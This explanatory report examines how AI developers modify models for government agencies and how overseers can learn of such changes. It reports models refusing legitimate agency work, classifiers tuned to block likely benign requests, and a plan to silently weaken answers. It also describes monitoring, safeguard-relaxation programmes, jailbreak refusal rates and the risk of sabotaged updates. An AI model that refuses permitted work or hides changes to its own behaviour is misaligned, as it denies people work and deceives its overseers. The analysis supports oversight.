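# Undisclosed modification of deployed AI models for government customers, and how it is overseen

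## What counts as an undisclosed modification?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text, and increasingly carries out tasks on a computer, using patterns learned from very large collections of data. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their models to the public, businesses and governments. U.S. intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court issued the ruling in a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, the current administration's name for the Department of Defense. Some agencies receive a government version of a model, which behaves differently from the public version because its weights, instructions or filters differ. For example, it may refuse fewer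 requests.

An undisclosed modification is a change to a deployed model whose existence, content or effect someone withholds from a person or body responsible for overseeing the model. A version made for a government is therefore not necessarily an undisclosed modification. Applying this definition requires some knowledge of what a developer can change and what it normally discloses when it releases a model.

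### The parts of a deployed model

The core of a deployed AI system is its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer sets them by training the model, first on a large amount of text and then, in a stage called post-training, on examples and feedback that teach it to act as an assistant and to decline certain requests. These trained refusals are encoded in the weights, so anyone who runs a copy of the weights gets them too.

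Before each conversation, the model also receives standing instructions, called a system prompt, that users normally do not see. A developer can rewrite this text in minutes, and the changes can affect how safely the model behaves. When Anthropic tested the model it released in June 2026, it found that some responses to users talking about suicide and self-harm had become worse. It largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt of its consumer app (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). A customer who runs the same weights with a different system prompt does not get that fix.

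Filters, or classifiers, are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. If a user of Claude Fable 5, the general-release form of the June model, asks about certain areas of cybersecurity or biology, a classifier flags the request, and the app passes it to an older model and notifies the user. Monitoring searches records of customer activity for misuse so that staff can investigate and close accounts, although some monitors can also halt a task while it is running. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of the company's preparations for releasing its GPT-6 Astra model, describes much the same layers. The term "safeguards" covers all these layers, along with controls on who may hold an account.

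A trained refusal and a filter's block can look the same to the user, but they have different causes, and OpenAI tests them separately. It ran the main safety evaluations for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with the surrounding filters switched off, to see how the model itself behaves. A block also doesn't always mean that the request was dangerous. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably benign, because a looser setting would miss more of the dangerous ones.

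That margin most affects people whose ordinary work sounds alarming. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the U.S. public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California saw no evidence that the agency thought the limits were malicious or even careless. This example shows why a government customer might ask for a change and why a developer might agree.

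How often a model refuses depends heavily on what people ask it. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one set of cyber "jailbreaks", prompts that try to trick a model past its refusals, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to refuse harmless requests. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a government version "refuses less" unless they know which requests it covers.

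### Rules on paper and limits in software

Unlike a safeguard, a usage policy is the developer's written list of what customers may and may not do. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for instance, forbids designing weapons and tracking people without their consent, and the company enforces it by warning customers, limiting their access or cutting them off. Anthropic notes there that being blocked does not by itself mean a user has broken the policy. A customer can also break the policy without any filter detecting it.

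In a government deployment, the policy may be the only limit on how the model is used. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the policy covering the Department of War's use of Claude "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see whether the department follows it.

A contract can change while the model stays the same. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that the military would get ChatGPT through an internal platform, GenAI.mil. OpenAI had accepted an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets an agency use a model for any purpose the law permits, regardless of the developer's own policy. But *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI supplied the same ChatGPT everyone else uses, which could still decline a prompt. According to the same article, Google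 and xAI had accepted the clause earlier and had also removed some restrictions from the models themselves, which is a change to the product.

People often conflate the two in public argument. Later that month, OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that other AI labs had reduced or removed their guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI was defending its own contract against a competitor's at the time, and it named no specific change to any model. A reader who wants to know whether a model was modified has to ask about its weights, instructions and filters, because news stories about contract language usually don't answer that question.

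### What the public normally gets to see

Before a large developer releases a powerful model to the public, it usually tests the model under a safety framework, its published rules for which tests and safeguards a model needs before anyone uses it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds of dangerous capability, and a model that crosses one needs stronger protection before release. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and it restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group at first.

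The other is a system card, which reports the test results and describes the safeguards. These cards have become long. Anthropic's card for the June model runs to more than 300 pages and includes work by outside testers such as METR, a research organization, and the UK AI Security Institute. Some findings are uncomfortable for the company. In one exercise, teams of biologists used the model to help design a defense against an invented crop disease, and two of the three generalist teams did better than all three teams that included specialists. Cards also include change logs. OpenAI amended the Astra card on three dates in its first month, once to correct health scores that a faulty test setup had distorted.

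A developer can put a less restricted version through this process openly. The June model's weights are used in both Claude Fable 5, which is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted and goes only to vetted partners, at first those who defend critical software. Anthropic described both in a single card and stated which one it had used in each test. It also released a card for Mythos 5's successor, in which it admitted that the new model gave undesirable answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent models had. These releases set a precedent for telling outsiders that a version with fewer safeguards exists, roughly who gets it and how it performs.

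### Hidden in what respect, and from whom

Whether a change counts as undisclosed depends on what is hidden and from whom. What is hidden may be that the change exists, what it consists of, or what effect it has. It may be hidden from the public, legislators, regulators, the developer's own safety staff, or the agency that uses the model. The public is included even though it oversees these arrangements only loosely, as voters and the press oversee a government. The developer's safety staff are included because they cannot apply their framework to a version they do not know exists.

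A company can disclose a modification publicly without the people it affects being able to tell when it is applied. The original card for Fable 5 announced safeguards that would make the model less useful for building competing frontier models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the card as saying that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anyone could read that the safeguards existed and broadly how they worked, but a programmer who received a deliberately weakened answer could not tell. After researchers protested, the company switched to a visible fallback and recorded the switch in the card's change log. The episode falls outside the definition because an ordinary programmer has no oversight role, but it would have counted if the customer had been an agency that must answer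 for its use of the model.

Suppose a company announces a model for intelligence agencies and says that it refuses less when handling secret documents, but publishes no test results. (Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models in similar terms, adding that they had undergone the same safety testing as its other models.) The public knows that the model exists, but the content and effect of the modification are hidden from them. The announcement doesn't establish whether they are hidden from anyone else. If the company's safety staff ran the tests and a legislative committee's cleared staff have read the results, the modification is undisclosed only to the public. If the committee has only the press release, the modification is undisclosed to legislators as well.

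Suppose that an agency asks its supplier to relax a filter on questions about explosives, and an engineer does so the same afternoon. The model keeps its name and nobody updates the system card. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reports that Google has agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, but it is not clear from the agreement whether Google has made any adjustments. In the hypothetical case, the agency knows about the change because it asked for it. The public, legislators and regulators do not know, and the supplier's safety staff may not either. They are worse off than if they had no information, because the published card still describes the old setting. If nobody measured what else the relaxed filter lets through, nobody is withholding that result, but an overseer who knew of the change could have demanded the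 measurement.

In the last case, by contrast, a supplier changes a model without telling the customer. It replaces the model behind an agency's system with a newer one that makes more mistakes when summarizing foreign-language reports. The supplier may have no bad motive, and the new model may even have stricter safeguards than the old one. This is still an undisclosed modification, because the agency is answerable for work it does with a different model from the one it tested.

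Whether a supplier could modify a deployed model without disclosing it depends on where the model runs. OpenAI has said publicly that its agreement with the Department of War covers cloud deployment only, and that it runs and updates the classifiers itself. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic has no backdoor access to its technology once it is deployed in a national security system. A supplier that controls the safeguards after deployment can enforce its own limits, but it could also alter the product without the agency noticing. A supplier without that access could do either only by delivering a new version.

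### Secret operations and secret products

Governments have good reasons to keep much of their AI use secret. Publishing operational details, such as which unit uses a model, on what data, against whom and with what result, could get people killed. These details are different from facts about the product, such as whether the supplier retrained the weights, which filters are off, who approved the changes and the test results. For example, a legislator can learn that a filter on explosives is off without learning anything about a mission.

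Some product facts are sensitive. A list of the languages in which a supplier had improved a model would reveal to a foreign government where the agency is focusing its attention, and a detailed account of a filter's weak points would help anyone trying to get past the same filter in the public product. Such facts should go only to cleared reviewers, the inspectors, auditors and legislative staff who have permission to see classified information, but their sensitivity does not justify withholding them from everyone.

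A developer can also publish the rule and keep individual cases private. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) lists what the company considers before loosening its policy for a government body, including the body's legal authorities and the degree of "independent and democratic oversight" over it, but does not include the contracts themselves. The page, dated March 2026, gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what Anthropic may allow and states that all other restrictions remain, including the ban on malicious cyber operations. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January the policy for the Department of War's platform partners also permitted offensive cyber operations and certain intelligence collection. Perhaps Anthropic does not regard lawful offensive operations as malicious, or did not mean the page to cover that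 contract. Either way, someone who read only the page would have underestimated what the military was allowed to do.

### Models lent for testing

Governments also receive models with reduced or removed safeguards in order to test them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the U.S. Department of Commerce, tests new models for national security risks, often before their public release. It had completed more than 40 such evaluations by May 2026. Developers "frequently provide" it with models that have reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, its parent agency.

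A tester who wants to know whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon learns little from a refusal, because a model that refuses may still be able to help. Developers also remove safeguards for tests in their own laboratories. For much of its biological testing, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version, from which it had removed the safeguards against harmful answers. Even that version showed some tendency to hold back on a small fraction of the tasks.

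Testing access differs from operational access in how people use the output. Testers ask for dangerous material to grade it, while an analyst or military planner asks because somebody intends to act on the answer. A report that "the government has a version without safeguards" could describe either kind of access, and the government can have both at once. OpenAI's statement that it was not giving the Department of War "guardrails off" models described an operational contract, and it would still be true if evaluators elsewhere in government were testing such a model.

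The two may be hard to separate in practice. Evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's work, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. NIST's announcement includes no rule for what happens to a copy after testing ends. If an agency kept one and used it for real work, it would have an operational version with its safeguards off, even though no engineer had changed anything since the developer handed it over.

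## How can a developer change a deployed model for one customer?

A developer can change what one customer receives in at least six ways, each reaching deeper into the product than the last. It can grant a written exception to the usage policy, which leaves the software unchanged. It can give the model different standing instructions, or loosen the filters or monitoring around it, without changing the model itself. It can also train the model further, which changes the weights, or build a separate model for the customer. Finally, it can hand over the weights to run on the customer's own machines, after which the customer may be able to make changes itself. Developers publish little about who must approve such changes internally, so outsiders have to infer who would notice a change from the work needed to make it.

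| Route | Who can make the change | How quickly someone can reverse it | Record it leaves | Who at the developer would notice | What the developer can see afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception to the usage policy | Executives and lawyers, with the customer's agreement | When the parties renegotiate or the contract ends | A signed contract | Legal, policy and government sales staff | The same as before |
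| Different standing instructions | An engineer, or the customer if the service allows it | Minutes | A version history, if anyone keeps one | Perhaps only the engineers on that account | The same as before |
| Looser filters or monitoring for one account | The developer's safeguards staff, or a cloud company that resells the model | Minutes to days on a hosted service | An application, an approval notice and an account setting | The safeguards staff, unless a reseller handled it | Less than before, if the change affects monitoring |
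| Further training of the weights | Engineers with access to the weights and enough computing power | Quickly, if the old model is still available | Training logs, a new set of weights and any test results | Research staff, and safety staff if they test the result | Depends on where the model runs |
| A separate model for the customer | Several teams, over a longer period | As soon as the customer accepts a replacement | All of the above, usually with a product name and contract | Many people, though few may know the details | Depends on where the model runs |
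| Weights on the customer's machines | The customer or its contractor, after delivery | Only with the customer's cooperation | A delivery record, then whatever the customer logs | Staff who arrange the delivery, but perhaps nobody for later changes | Only what the customer shares |

### Terms and instructions

Anthropic grants a government customer an exception to its usage policy only if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. As of March 2026, it offered exceptions only for models at AI Safety Level 2, the second level on its scale of model risk. Negotiating an exception can take a long time. For example, Anthropic and the Department of War exchanged emails and draft clauses for three months over the department's demand for an "all lawful uses" clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

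A signed contract leaves a clear record, but a company could also grant exceptions less formally. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, described a December 2025 meeting to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said officials would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception to one of its two limits. If an exception were granted by phone, someone's notes might be the only record an auditor could find.

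Standing instructions are easier to change than a contract, and easier to lose track of. On many commercial services, the customer or the contractor that builds its software adds instructions to the developer's. Editing these instructions doesn't change the model's name or its published test results. Unless the editor saves the earlier wording, a later reviewer can't tell which instructions the model had in a given week.

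Public accounts don't always show how a model was adapted for a customer. For example, when the court described how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention got a usable Claude, it didn't specify whether anyone changed the instructions, the filters or the model itself.

### Filters relaxed for vetted customers

Companies routinely relax filters for individual business customers. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's and other models through its Azure cloud, lets every customer adjust how severe content must be before a filter acts. Customers who want to turn the filters partly or fully off must apply using a form, and Microsoft considers only those with a dedicated account team or in an eligible program. It uses a second form for changes to abuse monitoring and may apply stricter criteria to some advanced models. Because Microsoft makes these decisions, it holds the paperwork, and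 the company that trained the model may not have a copy.

The developers have built similar programs for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders can make the same requests. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. The lowest, Defense Access, covers work such as analyzing malicious software. Red Team Access is for up to 75 people in an organization who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. Specialized Access allows up to 25 people to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews every application for it "in collaboration with the US government".

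Government teams can apply too. For Red Team Access, a government team must name its leader, give its approximate size and confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. It also needs evidence of its skills, such as professional certifications. If a US agency then sought Specialized Access, the US government would take part in the review. Its involvement may be sensible for judging whether a test of a power grid is genuine, but it is not an independent check on the agency.

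Approval under the program changes only Anthropic's cyber safeguards, so the biology filters stay on and the usage policy still applies in full. On most products, an administrator must then turn on the approved access for particular users. In Anthropic's developer console, an organization that exceeds its user limit loses that access everywhere until it is back within the limit. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies.

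An agency that obtained looser filters through this program would have documents to show its inspector general, the official who audits an agency from within. It could download its application and the program terms. It would also have a notice like Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email telling one customer that the company had "adjusted the safeguards" on the accounts it listed. An unannounced adjustment by an engineer might leave only a changed setting.

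OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber. Government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones, according to a source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). OpenAI warns customers that a contract or purchase does not by itself guarantee access to its most permissive cyber model. The program has public rules but no public list of members. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, it confirmed that the group included the U.S. government but declined to name the organizations.

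### Monitoring the developer cannot read

Developers that loosen filters for customers often want to see more of what those customers do. Anthropic requires customers in its cyber program to let it retain their data, although it exempts some organizations for internal use. OpenAI may restrict its permissive models where it keeps no data or where customers reach them through another company's platform, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Both companies accept weaker prevention in return for a better chance of detecting misuse later.

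Monitoring usually combines software with people. In Microsoft's standard arrangement, software looks for patterns such as how often a customer's requests trigger the filters and how serious the content is. Microsoft says authorized employees may then read the flagged material once a manager has approved their access. A customer can apply to have human review removed, but Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" without it.

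Banks, law firms and public bodies often can't let a supplier's staff read their files. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system for them that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage. Anthropic's software analyzes a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse, including stolen passwords and attempts to develop biological or cyber weapons. It sends any warnings to the customer without an Anthropic employee having to look at them. The Stack reported that OpenAI had described similar technology a day before an Anthropic employee confirmed the plan.

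This works well against a thief or a rogue employee, whom the organization wants to catch, but less well when the organization itself is misusing the model. If an agency's leadership ordered a prohibited use, the warnings would go to people who answer to that leadership.

Anthropic gets even less information from its Claude Gov models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that their monitoring records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene. The scores could still be used as evidence. A reviewer with a security clearance who obtained them could look for unusual clusters and ask the agency what it was doing at the time, without Anthropic seeing any classified prompts.

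### New weights

Removing a filter may change very little if the model's own training still leads it to refuse. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes OpenAI's test of three versions on requests for advanced security work, such as combining several software flaws into one attack. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of the requests. The version in the Blue tier of Daybreak, OpenAI's program for cyber defenders, runs without the system-level cyber filters and responded to 2%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a separate model for Daybreak's Red tier, responded to 95%.

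On these requests, nearly all of the difference came from changing the model rather than removing the filters. Filters may matter more for other requests, because these came from the kind of work for which OpenAI offers the Red tier.

The looser safeguards mattered a good deal on a milder task. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what happened when a user asked for a working demonstration of a published security flaw. The default service flagged or declined the request, while the version of GPT-5.5 for vetted customers completed it. When the user asked to try the demonstration on a live target, the vetted version also declined, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber went ahead. An overseer who learns that an agency has "the filters off" would therefore still need to ask whether its model has the same weights as the public one.

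Further training can change a model's behavior without making it more capable. OpenAI described GPT-5.5-Cyber as "primarily trained to be more permissive" and did not expect it to beat the standard model on every cyber test. OpenAI had aimed to make its predecessor, GPT-5.4-Cyber, refuse less and to give it new abilities. Capability scores could therefore stay much the same after a change that matters a great deal to an overseer. Training for one purpose can also change other behavior unintentionally.

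OpenAI gave these versions their own names and announced them. Nothing technical stops a developer from sending one customer's requests to retrained weights under the old name. But retraining takes computing time, and somebody has to store and deploy the new weights, so more people would know about it than about an edited instruction, and more records would survive. Safety staff would probably learn of it if the developer's rules required them to run tests before deployment, or if they controlled access to the computers that serve the model.

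A model built for one class of customer is harder to hide, but it is also harder for outsiders to judge. Anthropic announced that it had built Claude Gov using feedback from government customers, and that the models were better at the languages and dialects those customers need and at understanding cybersecurity data. The announcement describes these results but not how the company trained the models, so a reader can't tell whether Claude Gov is a light adjustment of the public version or substantially different. Only people with access to the agencies' systems can test Claude Gov by using it, as the public can with a commercial model.

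### Where the model runs

The same change can be easy or impossible for a developer to make, depending on who operates the computers that run the model. If the model runs on the developer's own cloud, the developer can adjust filters, replace the model and suspend an account from its own offices. Many civilian officials use such services. OpenAI offers federal agencies ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organizations, under a 27-month agreement that began in October 2026.

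When a model is hosted on another company's cloud, that company is also involved in changing or withdrawing it, though this need not cause delay. In June 2026, Anthropic asked Amazon Web Services to revoke all users' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing a U.S. export control directive. The models had been available there for three days, InfoQ (2026) reported. A developer can use the power to revoke access to stop a dangerous use or to cut off a customer in the middle of its work. Military buyers have such a cutoff in mind when they ask for more independence from suppliers.

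A government cloud is a separate set of data centers or accounts that meets official security rules. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) mentions ChatGPT Gov, a customized ChatGPT that can run in one such cloud, Microsoft's Azure Government. Knowing that a model runs in a government cloud isn't enough to know who controls its safeguards. OpenAI says it runs the safeguards itself in its cloud deployment for the Department of War, but another contract could give control to the cloud company or the agency.

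On an isolated classified network, the developer's role can be limited to delivering the model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic only supplies its models there, either to the department or to a main contractor, and has no access to them once they are in use. The weights don't change by themselves, and to alter them Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one.

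The department and the cloud companies run security tests and their own evaluations before the department approves a new model for operations. They give the model prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with earlier results and with people's responses. Anthropic answers questions and requests but doesn't run or supervise the tests. Its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, told the court that updates also need approval from the government and its cloud provider (*Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War*, 2026).

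The department first argued that Anthropic might interfere with a model during an operation. It later dropped that argument and said instead that a future update could arrive already sabotaged. The court found no reason to suspect Anthropic in particular and noted that many defense software suppliers could try to add unwanted functions to an update without detection. On such a network, a supplier could therefore make an undisclosed modification mainly at delivery, and testing at that point is the agency's main chance to find it.

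Isolation can also limit a supplier's ability to fix faults or correct harmful behavior, according to DevX's *Anthropic Says Pentagon-Deployed AI Immutable*. If Anthropic fixed a serious weakness in the public model, the classified copy would still have that weakness until the department had tested and accepted a replacement. Even while the weights stay fixed, the people who run the network may be able to change the instructions, connect new databases or remove a filter. The supplier could then truthfully report that it had changed nothing, even though the system behaved quite differently from the one it delivered.

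A model can also run on a device in the field, such as a laptop, vehicle or drone. The device may have no network connection for days, so the safeguards have to run on it too. Withdrawing a faulty version means reaching every copy, and an inspector would first need to know which devices hold which version. According to ExecutiveGov, OpenAI has ruled out such deployments for the Department of War, partly because they could lead to autonomous lethal weapons.

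### Engineers inside the agency

Suppliers also send forward-deployed engineers to work alongside a customer's staff, often at the customer's site. These engineers typically connect the model to the customer's data and software, write and test instructions, and find out why the model refuses a task or performs it incorrectly. In a secret program, both the engineers and their company need security clearances. The government took 18 months to vet Anthropic before granting it clearance for Top Secret work.

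OpenAI presents these employees as a safeguard. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department to deploy its AI models* reports that the company is sending engineers to the Department of War to help ensure that its models are safe. ExecutiveGov adds that cleared safety researchers will stay involved. Such employees could notice a prohibited use that remote monitoring would miss. About half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency, the U.S. electronic intelligence service, according to a report covered by Ferreira (2026), *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*.

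That report doesn't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's statements in court that it can't access the department's systems. A company may have no remote access while a few of its employees work on site with whatever permissions the agency gives them. But the rest of the company may not know what those employees change. An embedded engineer might help the agency rewrite an instruction or loosen a filter and be legally barred from describing the change to colleagues without clearances, who may include the people who wrote the company's safety framework.

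The engineer also has a conflict of interest. Their job is to make the model do what the agency wants, and the person best placed to notice a risky change may be the one who made it. A developer could reduce this conflict by getting a security clearance for a member of its safety staff who doesn't report to the team serving that customer, and giving that person the right to see each change before it takes effect.

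## What is known about the versions supplied to government agencies?

Much of the public record on government versions starts in July 2025, when the U.S. Department of Defense signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to develop AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks across a range of missions. In announcing the awards, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office called its approach "commercial-first" and did not mention any change to the companies' models (CDAO, 2025).

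Later information comes from company statements, contract documents the government released during a lawsuit, and people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Company statements may be selective, but critics can hold companies to them. Contracts are better evidence of what the parties agreed to than of what engineers then did. Anonymous accounts are often the only source on classified work, but outsiders can rarely check them.

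The contract papers run to more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that all four companies agreed to exchange information with the department. The companies would give it access to their best language models and brief it on how those models performed. In return, they could receive test datasets built around military tasks and briefings on missions and threats. The department hoped this would allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. That could mean retraining a model for the military or passing on feedback that improves the next public release.

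As the work went on, the parties added to what the companies had to deliver. The government redacted the descriptions of these additions, citing both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, so some of the redactions may protect a supplier's business rather than military operations. The redacted documents show that the department was buying more than before, but not whether any of the additions was a modified model.

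The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models for the department. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessors should make the forecasts.

Only OpenAI's documents include a contract for use on classified networks. An amendment dated February 27, 2026 lets the company's engineers work in combatant commands, the headquarters that direct U.S. forces in the field. The government redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The xAI and Google documents have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, which may contain one. Two other documents concern how often OpenAI's model should refuse military requests, and both OpenAI and the department call them drafts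 released by mistake.

### Anthropic's Claude Gov

Agencies were using a government version of Anthropic's models before the company signed its July 2025 contract. In June 2025, Anthropic announced that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" had already deployed its Claude Gov models and that only people working in classified environments could use them. An unnamed person familiar with the product told Nextgov/FCW that the models could run in top secret environments (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*).

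The company listed "refuse less when engaging with classified information" among the product's improvements. The change has a plausible innocent explanation. Intelligence analysts routinely work with documents marked "Secret", which a public model may refuse to process because they look like leaks.

Nine months later, Anthropic described a broader change in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the government. The complaint states that Claude Gov is "less prone to refuse" requests that would be off limits to civilians, such as handling classified documents, military operations and threat analysis. The 2025 announcement alone could have suggested that the change concerned only secrecy markings, but the complaint shows that it also concerned the subject of the request. Anthropic had an interest in showing the court how accommodating it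 had been, but a company's lawyers answer to the court for the facts they plead, so the complaint is better evidence than a press release.

The complaint also mentions a "custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks". This version is probably Claude Gov. If so, Claude Gov's weights differ from the public model's, because fine-tuning is further training. How much they differ is unclear. Neither the announcement nor the complaint gives a refusal rate for any set of requests.

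Anthropic said that Claude Gov "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models". Read literally, this means that Anthropic ran its standard tests on the government models themselves. But some standard tests count a refusal as a pass, and a model trained to refuse less might well score worse on them. The announcement includes no results, so outsiders can't tell whether scores fell or, if they did, who decided that the lower scores were acceptable. In its complaint, Anthropic told the court that it had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, the two uses it refused to allow.

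Besides the fine-tuning, which makes the model more likely to answer an analyst's question, Anthropic loosened its rules on what analysts at some agencies may ask. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes exceptions to the usage policy that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. The company's examples include combating human trafficking and identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns. By the time of the complaint, this permission was in a government addendum to the usage policy.

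Anthropic itself decides which agencies qualify for exceptions. It considers an agency's legal powers, the oversight the agency is under, whether the model suits the proposed work, and whether the agency is willing to keep talking to the company. Anthropic's page on exceptions doesn't mention any outside reviewer of these decisions.

Anthropic's constitution, its main public account of the character and conduct it wants Claude to have, may not fully apply to Claude Gov. Anthropic wrote it for "mainline, general-access Claude models" and acknowledges in it that some specialized models "don't fully fit" it. The passage doesn't name those models, but Claude Gov is not a general-access model, so it falls outside the stated scope. Anthropic may still have trained it on much the same principles. A legislator who wanted to know which parts of the constitution apply to Claude Gov would have to ask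 Anthropic.

### Mythos at the National Security Agency

The evidence on Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced hacking abilities, is weaker because most of it comes from unnamed sources. In April 2026, the company restricted an early version, Mythos Preview, to about 40 organizations, of which it named 12. According to one source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) was among those it did not name. Anthropic had publicly disclosed the model and its limited release, but not that one of the users was an intelligence agency.

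In June, the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the arrangement, that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. According to Ferreira's summary, the Anthropic engineers working inside the agency were there to help it use the model and customize it for "specialized applications". The newspaper's sources didn't know whether the engineers took part in live operations. "Customizing" could mean anything from writing instructions to retraining the weights, so the report doesn't establish that the NSA's model had different weights from the one other customers received.

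The legal basis is also uncertain. The Pentagon had by then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation that a federal appeals court upheld in September, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Ferreira therefore found the NSA arrangement surprising, since the NSA is part of the Pentagon. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, which summarizes the same Financial Times report, states that the ban exempted deliveries to the NSA. Anthropic's public page on exceptions doesn't show which terms applied. It covers only models at AI Safety Level 2 and keeps the ban on malicious cyber operations.

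Another account suggests that the agency was using Mythos for defense. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The Economist's defense editor then cited a U.S. official who said Warner had misunderstood. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* relays the official's explanation that NSA staff had been attacking the government's own networks to find weaknesses. They had access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program to give selected organizations early use of the model.

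Both accounts could be true, because different teams in a large agency may have had different arrangements. An overseer would need to know which team had which version. Testing a network with its owner's permission is ordinary security work, and a model might do it with most of its safeguards on. Breaking into a foreign government's network is more likely to need a specific exception or a model with looser safeguards.

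Later events make it harder to say which version the NSA has now. Two people told Defense One that parts of the agency had lost access to the newer Mythos 5 in June, after the administration imposed export controls, though the NSA might still have been able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. The Commerce Department then let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. GovConWire relays a report that the department did not say how many organizations would get access or how it would choose them. If the NSA kept an older version that Anthropic's engineers had customized, a reviewer could learn little about it from the published tests of newer models.

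### Google's clause on safety settings

Google and the Pentagon have confirmed an April 2026 agreement on classified work. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) cites a Google spokesperson as saying that the company amended its contract to give the Pentagon API access, which lets a customer's own software send requests to a model. Google described this as access to "our commercial models" in a statement to Reuters, carried in The Star's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). The Pentagon declined to comment to Reuters.

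The Information, a technology news site, reported the most important term for this subject: Google must "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request", as quoted by 9to5Google. Google's statements to Reuters and 9to5Google didn't address the clause, but they are consistent with it, because Google could loosen the filters around a commercial model.

According to Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, Google would have to remove any safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). The quoted words are milder than that. "Assist in adjusting" could mean switching a filter off or raising its threshold slightly, and "safety settings" may or may not include refusals trained into the weights. If they don't, Google could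 relax every filter and still deliver a model that declines some requests.

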